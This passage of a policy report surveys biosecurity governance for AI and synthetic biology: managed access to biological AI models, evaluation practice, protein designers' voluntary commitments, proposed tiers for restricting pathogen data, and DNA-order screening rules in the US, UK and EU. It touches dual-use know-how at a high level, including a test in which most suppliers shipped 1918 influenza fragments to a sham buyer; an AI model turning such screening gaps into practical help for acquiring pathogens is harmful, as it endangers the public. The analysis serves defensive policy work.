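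In February 2026, Yassif wrote that NTI would next define clear risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. That August, *BioFirewall* (2026) described a prototype that combines screening, signed records of each design and tiered access, all of which NTI had recommended. But the software only provides a place to connect a system for checking users, which someone still has to run. In July, *BioTIER* reported that nobody had systematically deployed checks of institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity.

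### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is trying to build similar controls into a new system from the start. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine would use AI agents to help develop vaccines against new diseases, from monitoring pathogens to preparing applications for regulators. The system needs data on dangerous viruses to do this, so a malicious user might learn from it how to make a virus more dangerous.

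Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes a managed access system for data and tools, which would also protect patients' records and companies' secrets. CEPI also plans cybersecurity measures, risk assessments of the engine's models, and possibly an AI agent that watches the system and flags suspicious activity. It has asked RAND to identify ways someone might misuse the engine, and Sentinel Bio is supporting the biosecurity work.

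CEPI has some advantages over an academic developer. It can write conditions into its contracts with the laboratories it funds, and its staff will already know many of the people who need full access. But the engine is meant for use worldwide, and a public health official may need it urgently during an outbreak in a country where CEPI has few partners. Slow or biased access checks could then lead to deaths.

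CEPI and WHO's African office discussed the problem at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants said that decisions about whom to trust should consider local circumstances, and that representative and transparent bodies should oversee them. CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria set in advance. These aims can conflict, because fixed criteria are easy to apply consistently but may exclude someone in unforeseen circumstances.

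Technical development of the engine is just beginning, so it is too early to judge whether the controls work. CEPI's choice of managed access is weak evidence that outsiders find NTI's framework convincing, because Carter advises CEPI on biosecurity and co-wrote both documents, and three CEPI employees contributed to the framework.

### Comparing tests of dangerous abilities

Developers need evidence of what a model can do before they decide how closely to guard it. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI set up a third technical group within the forum to make such evidence easier to compare. NTI announced that the group's members would come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. SecureBio, which runs such tests, provides technical advice.

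Two testers can get different results from the same model. One may give it better tools or let it reason for longer, and may not report having done so. In NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, an overview from August 2026, the conveners distinguish three kinds of test:

- Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs particular tasks.
- Safeguard evaluations measure whether controls stop it from giving harmful help. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer.
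- Uplift studies compare how well people perform with and without AI. Their results depend on who takes part and what equipment they have.

The conveners say that none of these directly measures biological risk. If a new model scores much higher on a virology exam, the risk of an attack may hardly change as long as the likely attackers still cannot obtain materials or carry out the laboratory work. The risk may rise more if the model can work out why an experiment failed and so get an attacker past a step that would have stopped them. To draw a conclusion about risk, an assessor has to specify who the attacker is, what they already have and which obstacle the model removes.

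The group plans to write a research agenda and a common template for reporting results. It will not test or certify individual models, and developers will make their own release decisions. NTI invites the participants and does not publish their names. Participants may describe what others said in meetings but not who said it.

The group keeps participants' names secret, but participants may discuss only material that is already public and must not reveal exact prompts, ways around safeguards or laboratory instructions. These limits make it easier for Chinese and American specialists to meet. Some experts told Teran they feared that governments might apply export controls to model evaluations, which would make exchanging unpublished results legally risky. The limits also prevent the group from examining the confidential tests on which companies base many of their decisions.

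One planned exercise addresses the complaint that developers test models without deciding how much risk to accept. All participants will receive the same real or invented test result and say what they would do about the model's safeguards or release. If they disagree, the group will try to work out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or were willing to accept different amounts of risk.

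## Life scientists' own commitments and the proposal to restrict pathogen data

Some developers of biological AI models, the audience for NTI's framework, had already written rules for themselves. In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published ten voluntary commitments. Nearly two years later, another group of researchers proposed stricter rules that would legally limit who can obtain new data about dangerous viruses.

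### The protein designers' promises

The commitments grew out of a summit that the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held in October 2023. The guests included computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and people from the White House science office, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. Ten people then drafted *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (Carter, Curtis and colleagues, 2024). Some, such as Jeffrey Gray of Johns Hopkins University, design proteins. Others, including Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio and Sarah Carter, who later co-wrote NTI's framework, work for organisations that fund or advise the field.

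UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reported that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed the commitment at the start. A week later there were 154 signatories, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). By April 2025 there were 186, only 32 more after 13 months. The signatories include David Baker and Frances Arnold, who both won Nobel Prizes for work on proteins. GeekWire noted that nobody from Google DeepMind was among the early signatories. Two DeepMind researchers were on the list by April 2025.

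The most concrete promise is to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders to the industry's usual standard. A laboratory can keep it by changing supplier, and an outsider with access to the laboratory's invoices could check whether it complied. Signatories also promise to help improve screening, for instance by looking for gaps.

The scientists' promises about software leave more to judgement. They will keep evaluating what their models can do, try to fix any "meaningful" safety or security risk before release, and limit the release of models whose risks they can't fix. But openness is the default, and the text warns against using safety as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". The remaining commitments are to do research that benefits society, help during disease outbreaks, develop better evaluation methods, review risks at regular secure meetings, report concerning research,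 explain risks to others and keep the text up to date.

The text sets no penalty for a signatory who breaks a promise. It has no one assigned to investigate complaints and no procedure for removing a signatory's name, and it lets signatories carry out the commitments in whatever way is "appropriate for them". Signing also doesn't commit a scientist's university or company. The commentary *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research* called the commitments long on principles and relatively short on concrete actions. That criticism is fair to most of the commitments but less fair to the promise about buying DNA, which is more specific than anything in the Tianjin guidelines.

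The group has continued to meet. In January 2025, protein designers and biosecurity specialists held a workshop to build on the commitments. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* sets out the actions they recommended to scientists, policy staff and funders.

### How many models have safeguards

The research group Epoch AI has twice surveyed biological AI models for safeguards. In the first survey, Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. The second, published in February 2026, is more useful for judging the protein designers' commitments because it covers models released since September 2024, six months after those commitments were made.

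For Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, researchers searched three databases of scientific papers and found about 34,000 candidates. They used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest, which left 1,196 AI models. Staff reviewed 72 prominent models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

Only 3.2% of the models had a documented safeguard, such as filtered training data or limits on access. Nearly all leading general-purpose models have safeguards, and they made up more than half of this group. Among the other models, 1.4%, or about 17, had a documented safeguard. About 3% of all the models had a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities before release.

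The true figures may be somewhat higher, because staff checked the safeguards that the software found but looked for ones it had missed only among the 72 prominent models. Scientists may also test a model without mentioning it in their paper. Many of these models do nothing dangerous, so a missing safeguard is not necessarily a failure. The low rate of testing is harder to excuse, because a developer usually has to assess a model at least briefly to know that it is harmless.

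Epoch AI did not count signatories' models separately, so nobody can tell from its figures whether signatories behave better than non-signatories. It also removed details of safeguards from the public version of its database, so researchers have to request them. This makes it harder for an attacker to find unprotected models, but also harder for colleagues to put pressure on a signatory who has done nothing. Sentinel Bio funded both counts.

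One explanation for the low numbers is how academics are promoted. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) is by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees. These committees took years to start crediting open-source software, and most still would not see a restricted release as a comparable achievement. A young scientist who follows the commitments strictly may therefore have less to show a committee than one who publishes everything.

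### The 2025 Asilomar conference

In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different species. Their conclusions shaped American safety rules and the biosafety levels that laboratories still use. For the 50th anniversary, in February 2025, Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute gathered more than 300 people there. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) mentions regulators, social scientists, entrepreneurs, artists and journalists among them, as well as biologists.

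The participants produced separate texts, called "entreaties", rather than negotiating one joint statement. They spent three months writing and revising these, and the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of attendees endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The group discussing data had considered Evo 2 as an example of how easily others can undo a developer's precautions. The entreaty on AI suggested "data access levels", watermarks, checks on users and better DNA screening. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* (Bromberg) acknowledges in its abstract that many such safeguards did not exist yet or lacked proper testing.

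More than 100 researchers at the conference, roughly a third of those attending, endorsed the general idea of data controls. The detailed proposal, with its five levels, came out a year later, and news reports confused the earlier endorsement with support for it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the 100 had endorsed the new framework, and *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) called it an open letter.

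### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The journal *Science* published the proposal on 5 February 2026. A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), explains how it would work. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much the data could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The name imitates the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond, so a BDL-3 dataset need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

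| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | None, though providers may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access; providers log and limit downloads and look for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | As above, plus accredited identity, hardware keys and watermarks |
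| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | As above, plus approval for each use and work inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential human pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | As above, plus advance screening of users, facial recognition and records of where data came from |

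Suppose a laboratory studies a virus from a family that could cause a human pandemic. The virus's genome sequences alone would be at BDL-1, and records of how fast each variant spreads would be at BDL-3. Sequences with notes identifying variants that spread better than the natural virus would be at BDL-4. The scientists could share the plain sequences much more freely than the notes.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect the "vast majority" of biological data to stay at BDL-0, but they don't give a percentage. The controls would still be broad for virologists, because BDL-1 covers every new sequence from a virus that infects an animal or plant. The controls cover only viruses, so data on the anthrax bacterium would be at BDL-0 as drafted, although anthrax is one of the agents that worried negotiators of the BWC protocol. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary, so a later version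 could add bacteria.

### Who would decide, and who could use the models

Under the proposal, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the detailed rules and revise them regularly. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would review this classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

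The rules would apply to every American laboratory, including private ones, whereas many existing research rules bind only institutions that take government money, such as grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Bloomfield and colleagues don't want the NIH to run the system permanently, because an agency that pays for research may judge its risks too leniently. But if Congress is slow, they would let the NIH and similar bodies abroad write the first version. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss using NIH grant conditions to enforce it.

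For BDL-3 and BDL-4 data, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", sending their code to a secure computer that holds the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way in England and the United States. A scientist could train an AI model inside the environment, but could not take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. The proposal gives little detail on who could use such a model afterwards. It includes the option of requiring safety tests and conditions for any model that leaves the environment, so NTI's framework for managing access to models could fill the gap.

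Some of the technology isn't ready. Existing environments are too small for the largest AI training runs, and watermarks in genetic data may not survive editing. Hiding data even from the people running the computers would require special hardware, and doing so throughout a research project may be impossible, according to the proposal itself.

### Why control data as well as models

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data are the hardest part of a dangerous biological model to obtain. Computing power and code are increasingly easy to get, while laboratory measurements of how viruses behave take money and expertise to produce. Controlling these data would also make it harder for outsiders to restore what a developer had left out of an open model. Moritz Hanke, a co-author, told Iraola Iribarren that limiting data may be among the most promising ways to reduce the risk, because open models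 are coming from all over the world.

Restricting pathogen data could even help open science. If the data needed to make a model dangerous were controlled, developers would have less reason to restrict the model.

There is fairly good evidence that training data affect how well biological models handle viruses. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins, and Evo 2's developers saw a similar effect with genomes. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reported that removing viral proteins made models of very different sizes worse at predicting viral proteins without harming their performance on others. The larger models generally lost more. These tests measured prediction, which is very different from designing a working virus.

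There is less evidence that the higher levels contain the right data. The authors assume that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, such as how strongly they bind to human cells, because genomes alone reveal too little about how a virus will spread or how sick it will make people. But they acknowledge that several existing models predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If future models can learn dangerous traits that way, the strictest controls will protect data an attacker doesn't need. The authors say they would then have to revise the framework.

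### Objections to restricting data

Some scientists fear that restrictions would slow vaccine development. Vaccine designers need the kind of data that the proposal would place at BDL-3 and BDL-4, such as which mutations let a virus escape immunity. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review, also points out that WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics.

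The authors reply that legitimate researchers would keep their access and that governments should lift the controls on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The outbreak exemption is necessary but would be hard to run. Somebody has to declare an outbreak significant, and sharing data is especially valuable in the first days, before that happens. Data published during the emergency would also stay public afterwards.

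Delay could be a problem between outbreaks too. The authors note that the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and that their decisions are hard to appeal. They therefore want guaranteed deadlines, though they don't say how long a decision should take.

Another objection is that the important data are already public. The proposal would not restrict existing data, so models could still learn from decades of published virus research. Its value depends on future experiments being much more informative than past ones, which is plausible because laboratories are learning to measure thousands of variants at a time. Yassif, the NTI adviser, also favours managing access to the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years, but she considers it an open question whether controls can be limited to human pathogens or must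 cover more of biology. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) adds that the most competitive AI models learn from enormous amounts of general data, so leaving out large parts of it would put a model at a disadvantage.

A system that classifies datasets one by one can also miss risks that arise when they are combined. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, warns that someone could combine individually low-risk records to reconstruct characteristics of a pathogen. Monitoring could reveal an unusual combination of downloads from the controlled levels, but BDL-0 requires no monitoring.

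Poorer laboratories would find the controls hardest to afford because secure environments are expensive, especially those with enough computing power to train AI. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, which would help small American laboratories, but users' fees could then cover its running costs. They propose no equivalent for laboratories in poorer countries. A university in Kenya might have to pay for access to data about a virus that threatens its own region.

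Deciding who classifies the data is difficult because the present definitions are vague. Each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI model certain things. The authors criticise American policy on dual-use research for using the same phrase, because it requires people to apply an uncertain standard. The laboratory in the example would also have to choose a level before it knew whether any variant would spread better than the natural virus. The authors say the board should replace the phrase with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until those lists exist, the data levels will depend on judgement as much as NTI's risk levels do.

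Finally, data cross borders easily. The authors say the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules. Rozenshtein and his guests say US laboratories generate most of the data at the higher levels, so an American law could still achieve something at first. But governments could keep training models on their own collections, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model has learned from data a government controls.

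### Who speaks for people outside the field

Critics of the 1975 conference call it an elitist attempt by scientists to avoid regulation. The same suspicion applies to the 2024 commitments. The commentary on them observed that they might reassure the public and "forestall onerous regulations". The commitments limit the work of the same people who signed them. Outsiders could join a separate list of supporters, but supporters have no duties and no stated role in revising the text.

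The two lists also differ geographically. None of the 186 signatories, the scientists who made the promises, gives an address in Africa or India. Six are in China and only one is in South America. Five of the supporters, who approved of the rules but did not make the promises, work in Africa, mostly in laboratory medicine or public health.

The 2025 Asilomar conference was much broader, but an entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of attendees. This rule let minorities publish their views and avoided the bargaining that slows the BWC talks, but it also means that an entreaty doesn't represent the whole conference. A separate conference at Asilomar in April 2026 brought together civil society, the AI industry, academics and officials. However, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that the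 organisers adopted the resulting principles themselves.

The paper on data levels has nine authors, all at American or British institutions, including a law professor and policy researchers as well as scientists. Five had support from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, directly or through its gifts to RAND. The authors say no funder influenced the work. Sharing a funder doesn't make their argument wrong, but it may help explain why the paper covers security in more detail than the needs of a public health laboratory in a poor country.

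Yet these authors trust scientists' self-regulation less than the protein designers did. They think it is probably inappropriate for scientists alone to regulate such risks, and they want elected lawmakers to set up the board and an independent body to hear appeals. Congress would give the rules an authority that a list of signatures can't, but only for Americans. A virologist abroad who needed American data would have to follow the board's rules without having had a vote for the Congress that created it. The board's five fields of expertise also don't include public health.

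## Screening of DNA orders by companies, governments and standards bodies

The protein designers could promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, because parts of the industry had been screening for about twenty years. Companies began screening voluntarily, agreed on a common protocol in 2009 and later supported laws that would require their competitors to screen too. Governments moved more slowly. In November 2026 the United States adopted a policy that backs screening with tests and penalties, but it covers only federally funded research.

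### How a supplier checks an order

A researcher usually orders DNA online, giving a name, an institution and a delivery address along with the sequence. Software compares the sequence, and the proteins it could produce, with databases of known genes. Under American guidance from 2010, suppliers were to find the closest match and, if it was a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, investigate, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

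A specialist then reviews each order the software flags. Under the main industry protocol, the specialist can accept the order, reject it or ask for more checks on the customer. The supplier asks what the DNA is for and looks for evidence that the customer does that kind of work. A customer with no institution or publications can offer references. If doubts remain, the supplier refuses the order and, in the United States, may contact the FBI. Contacting the FBI is awkward for suppliers because customers expect them to keep designs secret.

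Specialists are the expensive part of screening. DNA has become much cheaper to make, but a biologist's time has not, and suppliers told the American government in 2020 that screening was taking up a growing share of the cost of short sequences. A company that doesn't screen saves on salaries and can deliver sooner, and when profit margins are thin, even a small saving can win customers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening "modest" but says the market still favours companies that avoid it.

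*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening of DNA orders as a free-rider problem. A company that screens pays the whole cost, but everyone, including its competitors, benefits if it stops an attack. The least careful supplier also limits the protection, since a malicious customer can shop around.

Companies have their own reasons to screen. A supplier that sends a controlled sequence to the wrong person may break export rules or laws on dangerous pathogens, and a scandal would hurt the whole industry. These reasons were enough for several large firms to start screening, but they matter less to a small company in a country with no such rules.

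### From rival codes to one consortium

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American company Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared DNA orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. Most of the industry had no such checks. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, and showed that many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all.

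That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to influence regulation before an incident led to bad laws. They feared laws like one Congress passed in 2004, which made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to make smallpox virus without permission. It defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless virus used in the vaccine. The consortium worked out with the FBI how companies could report suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

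Five German companies formed a second group in 2007 and drafted a code under which human experts would examine worrying matches. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper and faster alternative in which software would check orders against a preselected, regularly updated list of worrying sequences, with no human review. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the automated method was weaker than the screening many firms already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

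On 19 November 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol closely resembled the German code and included human review. Competition between codes could easily have lowered standards, but public criticism seems to have prevented that. The companies also knew that the US government was paying attention. They had consulted the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security and State for over three years, according to the IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, and the US health department published draft guidance eight days after the launch.

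The IGSC protocol requires members to screen sequences and customers, keep records for eight years, refuse and report suspicious orders, and obey the relevant laws. By 2017 members had built a shared database of regulated pathogens. They also promised to supply DNA from those pathogens only to genuine laboratories. The protocol's latest version, from September 2024, closely follows US government guidance and bars members from selling such DNA to resellers that do not identify the final users.

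The consortium is better at setting rules than at checking whether members follow them. In 2022 it had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). To join, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but the consortium did not test it again. Participants in a workshop described in *Testing Sequence Screening* also said that the two sets of sequences used to test new members were "significantly out of date".

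Zakaria and colleagues cite a more demanding test, in which researchers posed as an organisation with no laboratory and ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. Membership made almost no difference in this test, although members may still do better than other companies at catching orders that are more obviously suspicious.

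### How much of the market the consortium covers

Supporters of voluntary screening often say that IGSC members account for 80 per cent of the market, a figure that dates from the consortium's launch. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) put the five founders' share of the synthetic DNA market at 80 per cent, while the trade magazine GEN said that they produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes.

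In 2006 most suppliers sold short pieces of DNA, and Epstein and colleagues note that gene-length sequences were still a small part of the market. Companies that made most of the world's genes could therefore have had a much smaller share of all synthetic DNA. Years later, IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* gave the same figure, "roughly 80% of the industry", for a consortium with many more members. It would be a coincidence if the share had stayed the same while both the market and the membership grew, so people have probably been repeating the old number. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) more cautiously credits the members with "the majority" of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

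Screening looks much less widespread when measured by number of companies rather than by market share. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that works on screening, has mapped more than 700 suppliers worldwide and found publicly identifiable screening at only 69, or under 10 per cent. The count probably understates how many screen, because some may do so without advertising it, and it counts small and large firms equally. It is still the more relevant figure for security, because someone planning an attack needs only one careless supplier, however small its market share.

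Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers, counted by company rather than by sales, to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it makes companies that don't screen harder for customers and journalists to shame.

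### An international standard and a new organisation

In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, which sets requirements for making gene fragments, genes and genomes. It includes provisions on screening, and Zakaria and colleagues describe it as the first globally negotiated technical standard on the subject. No country has to adopt it. It appeals to companies mainly because one recognised certificate could satisfy customers and regulators in several countries, as Hopkins points out. A government can also refer to the standard in its own law instead of writing technical rules from scratch.

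A standard does not help a supplier that lacks the software or staff to meet it. In 2020 NTI and the World Economic Forum called for a common screening tool that any company could use. Four people associated with NTI, including Jaime Yassif and Margaret Hamburg, the former head of the US drug regulator, then proposed a new organisation, according to NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience*. NTI launched IBBIS as an independent body in February 2024. Zakaria and colleagues, two of whom work for IBBIS or the screening provider SecureDNA, say that the founders put the common tool in Switzerland so it would not seem to belong to any one country's system.

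IBBIS has no power over suppliers. Longterm Wiki, an online reference compiled by software, describes it as a Swiss foundation with about ten staff and a $3 million launch grant from Founders Pledge, the charity that also funded INHR's dialogue on military AI. Its main product is the Common Mechanism, free software whose code anyone can inspect. IBBIS also runs a consortium that works to put screening standards into everyday practice.

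SecureDNA, a free screening system that began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, encrypts both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. The customer's design stays private, and nobody can search the list for ideas.

Free software removes one cost of screening, but suppliers still have to pay someone to investigate flagged orders. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a paper on the Common Mechanism, concluded that companies would need further incentives to adopt it, especially outside the United States. In interviews IBBIS conducted across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the companies they used, largely because few African governments have clear rules on DNA synthesis. A supplier in a country without such rules may also have nobody to report a suspicious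 order to.

### The American rules

In December 2006 a board that advised the American government recommended that scientists with federal grants should have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, because it was easier to update and did not require a new regulator. The health department issued the guidance in 2010. Some companies were relieved to have a common standard, while others said it was less strict than what the industry already did.

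Companies and scientists influenced the guidance through public comments, though the department rejected many of their suggestions. It dropped a proposal to exempt orders shorter than 200 base pairs after critics called the limit arbitrary. It would not compile a database of dangerous sequences, extend screening to short single-stranded DNA or give refused customers a right to appeal. By 2023, scientific advances and another round of comments had led it to extend the guidance to RNA, to sequences as short as 50 units and to makers of benchtop machines.

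President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 made screening a condition of federal funding. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from OSTP, the White House science office, presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI while gaining its benefits in biology. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. The first version, from April 2024, covered every sequence unique to a regulated pathogen. After comments from outside government, the September version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The change should reduce false alarms, but it also makes screening depend more on how well scientists understand each gene.

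The framework also relied on companies' own declarations. Biden's order had required two agencies to write technical standards and develop tests of suppliers' screening, but they had not produced them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the buying requirement was due to start, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised this order for creating uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight.

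The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists who receive federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and check every order of 50 or more units with software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A benchtop machine must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

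The new policy no longer relies on companies' own assurances. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run mock attacks on the software and the suppliers. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

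Several specialists welcomed the policy but doubted how well it would work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford as calling the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy was less sure that NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time, would get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that some key terms were vague, that someone could still split an order among several suppliers, and that the rules would give university biosafety officers a huge amount of work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to.

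The policy's most serious limit is that it applies only to people and organisations with federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no such funding. An attacker would be even less likely to have it. Suppliers could still end up screening an attacker's order if they find it simpler to screen everybody than to separate federally funded customers from the rest, but a supplier with no federally funded customers would not have this reason to screen.

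### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can close this gap, as the American advocacy group ARI argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), more than a year before the policy appeared. ARI wanted clear legal authority to regulate DNA synthesis outside federally funded research, including synthesis on benchtop machines.

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen DNA orders. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by November 2026, when NTI called for sponsors to combine the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. In NTI's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules for every supplier, reseller and machine maker serving American or foreign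 customers.

An open letter in June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials. Large suppliers such as Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have also endorsed legislation.

DNA suppliers that ask for regulation do so because of the free-rider problem. They already pay for screening, so a law would cost them little and would impose the same expense on cheaper rivals that don't screen. Their support also depends on which level of government makes the rule. In 2021 Maryland legislators considered a bill to certify suppliers, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for operating without a certificate. The Maryland Tech Council opposed it, arguing that the subject needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws. The sponsors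 withdrew the bill.

The suppliers' proposal could be right even though it serves their interests, but legislators should look closely at the details, because a large company can absorb the cost of complicated rules more easily than a small one. Hopkins suggests that public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services would help small suppliers comply without building their own systems. AEI likewise argues that uniform standards can prevent regulatory capture. This is plausible if the rules set how well a company must screen and leave it free to choose the software.

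A national law in the United States could also affect suppliers abroad. American customers buy an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, so many foreign companies would have to screen to keep them. Hopkins's view that this could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide is probably too hopeful, because most of those orders come from honest customers and a dishonest one could still go to a supplier that does not sell to Americans. Still, the prospect of American business gives exporters in China, which has no national screening rules, a reason to screen. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, already belong to the IGSC.

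### Britain and the European Union

The British government published guidance in October 2024 for suppliers, resellers, makers of benchtop machines and their customers. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask repeat customers to update their details every 18 months. Customers should say when an order contains a dangerous sequence and provide evidence of a legitimate use for it. The guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023, but following it is not a condition of funding. Zakaria and colleagues still described it as voluntary in June 2026.

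In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders and report suspicious transactions. Makers of benchtop DNA synthesis machines would have to build screening into them. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual worldwide revenue. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt the law in 2027, so the text could still change.

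Some of the economic argument for the European proposal comes from Zakaria and colleagues at RAND Europe, who compared the costs and benefits of screening in the EU and found that it could be worthwhile even after accounting for suppliers' and scientists' concerns. Such a calculation depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. Each member state would enforce the act, so audits of suppliers might be more thorough in some countries than in others.

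| Rule | Whom it covers | Binding force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Member companies | Voluntary commitment | In use; latest version September 2024 |
| ISO 20688-2 | Suppliers that adopt it | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Published in 2024 |
| US policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and, through them, their suppliers | Condition of funding, with penalties | Being phased in; full force in October 2027 |
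| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Private suppliers as well | Would be law | Not passed |
| UK guidance | Suppliers, machine makers and customers in Britain | Voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
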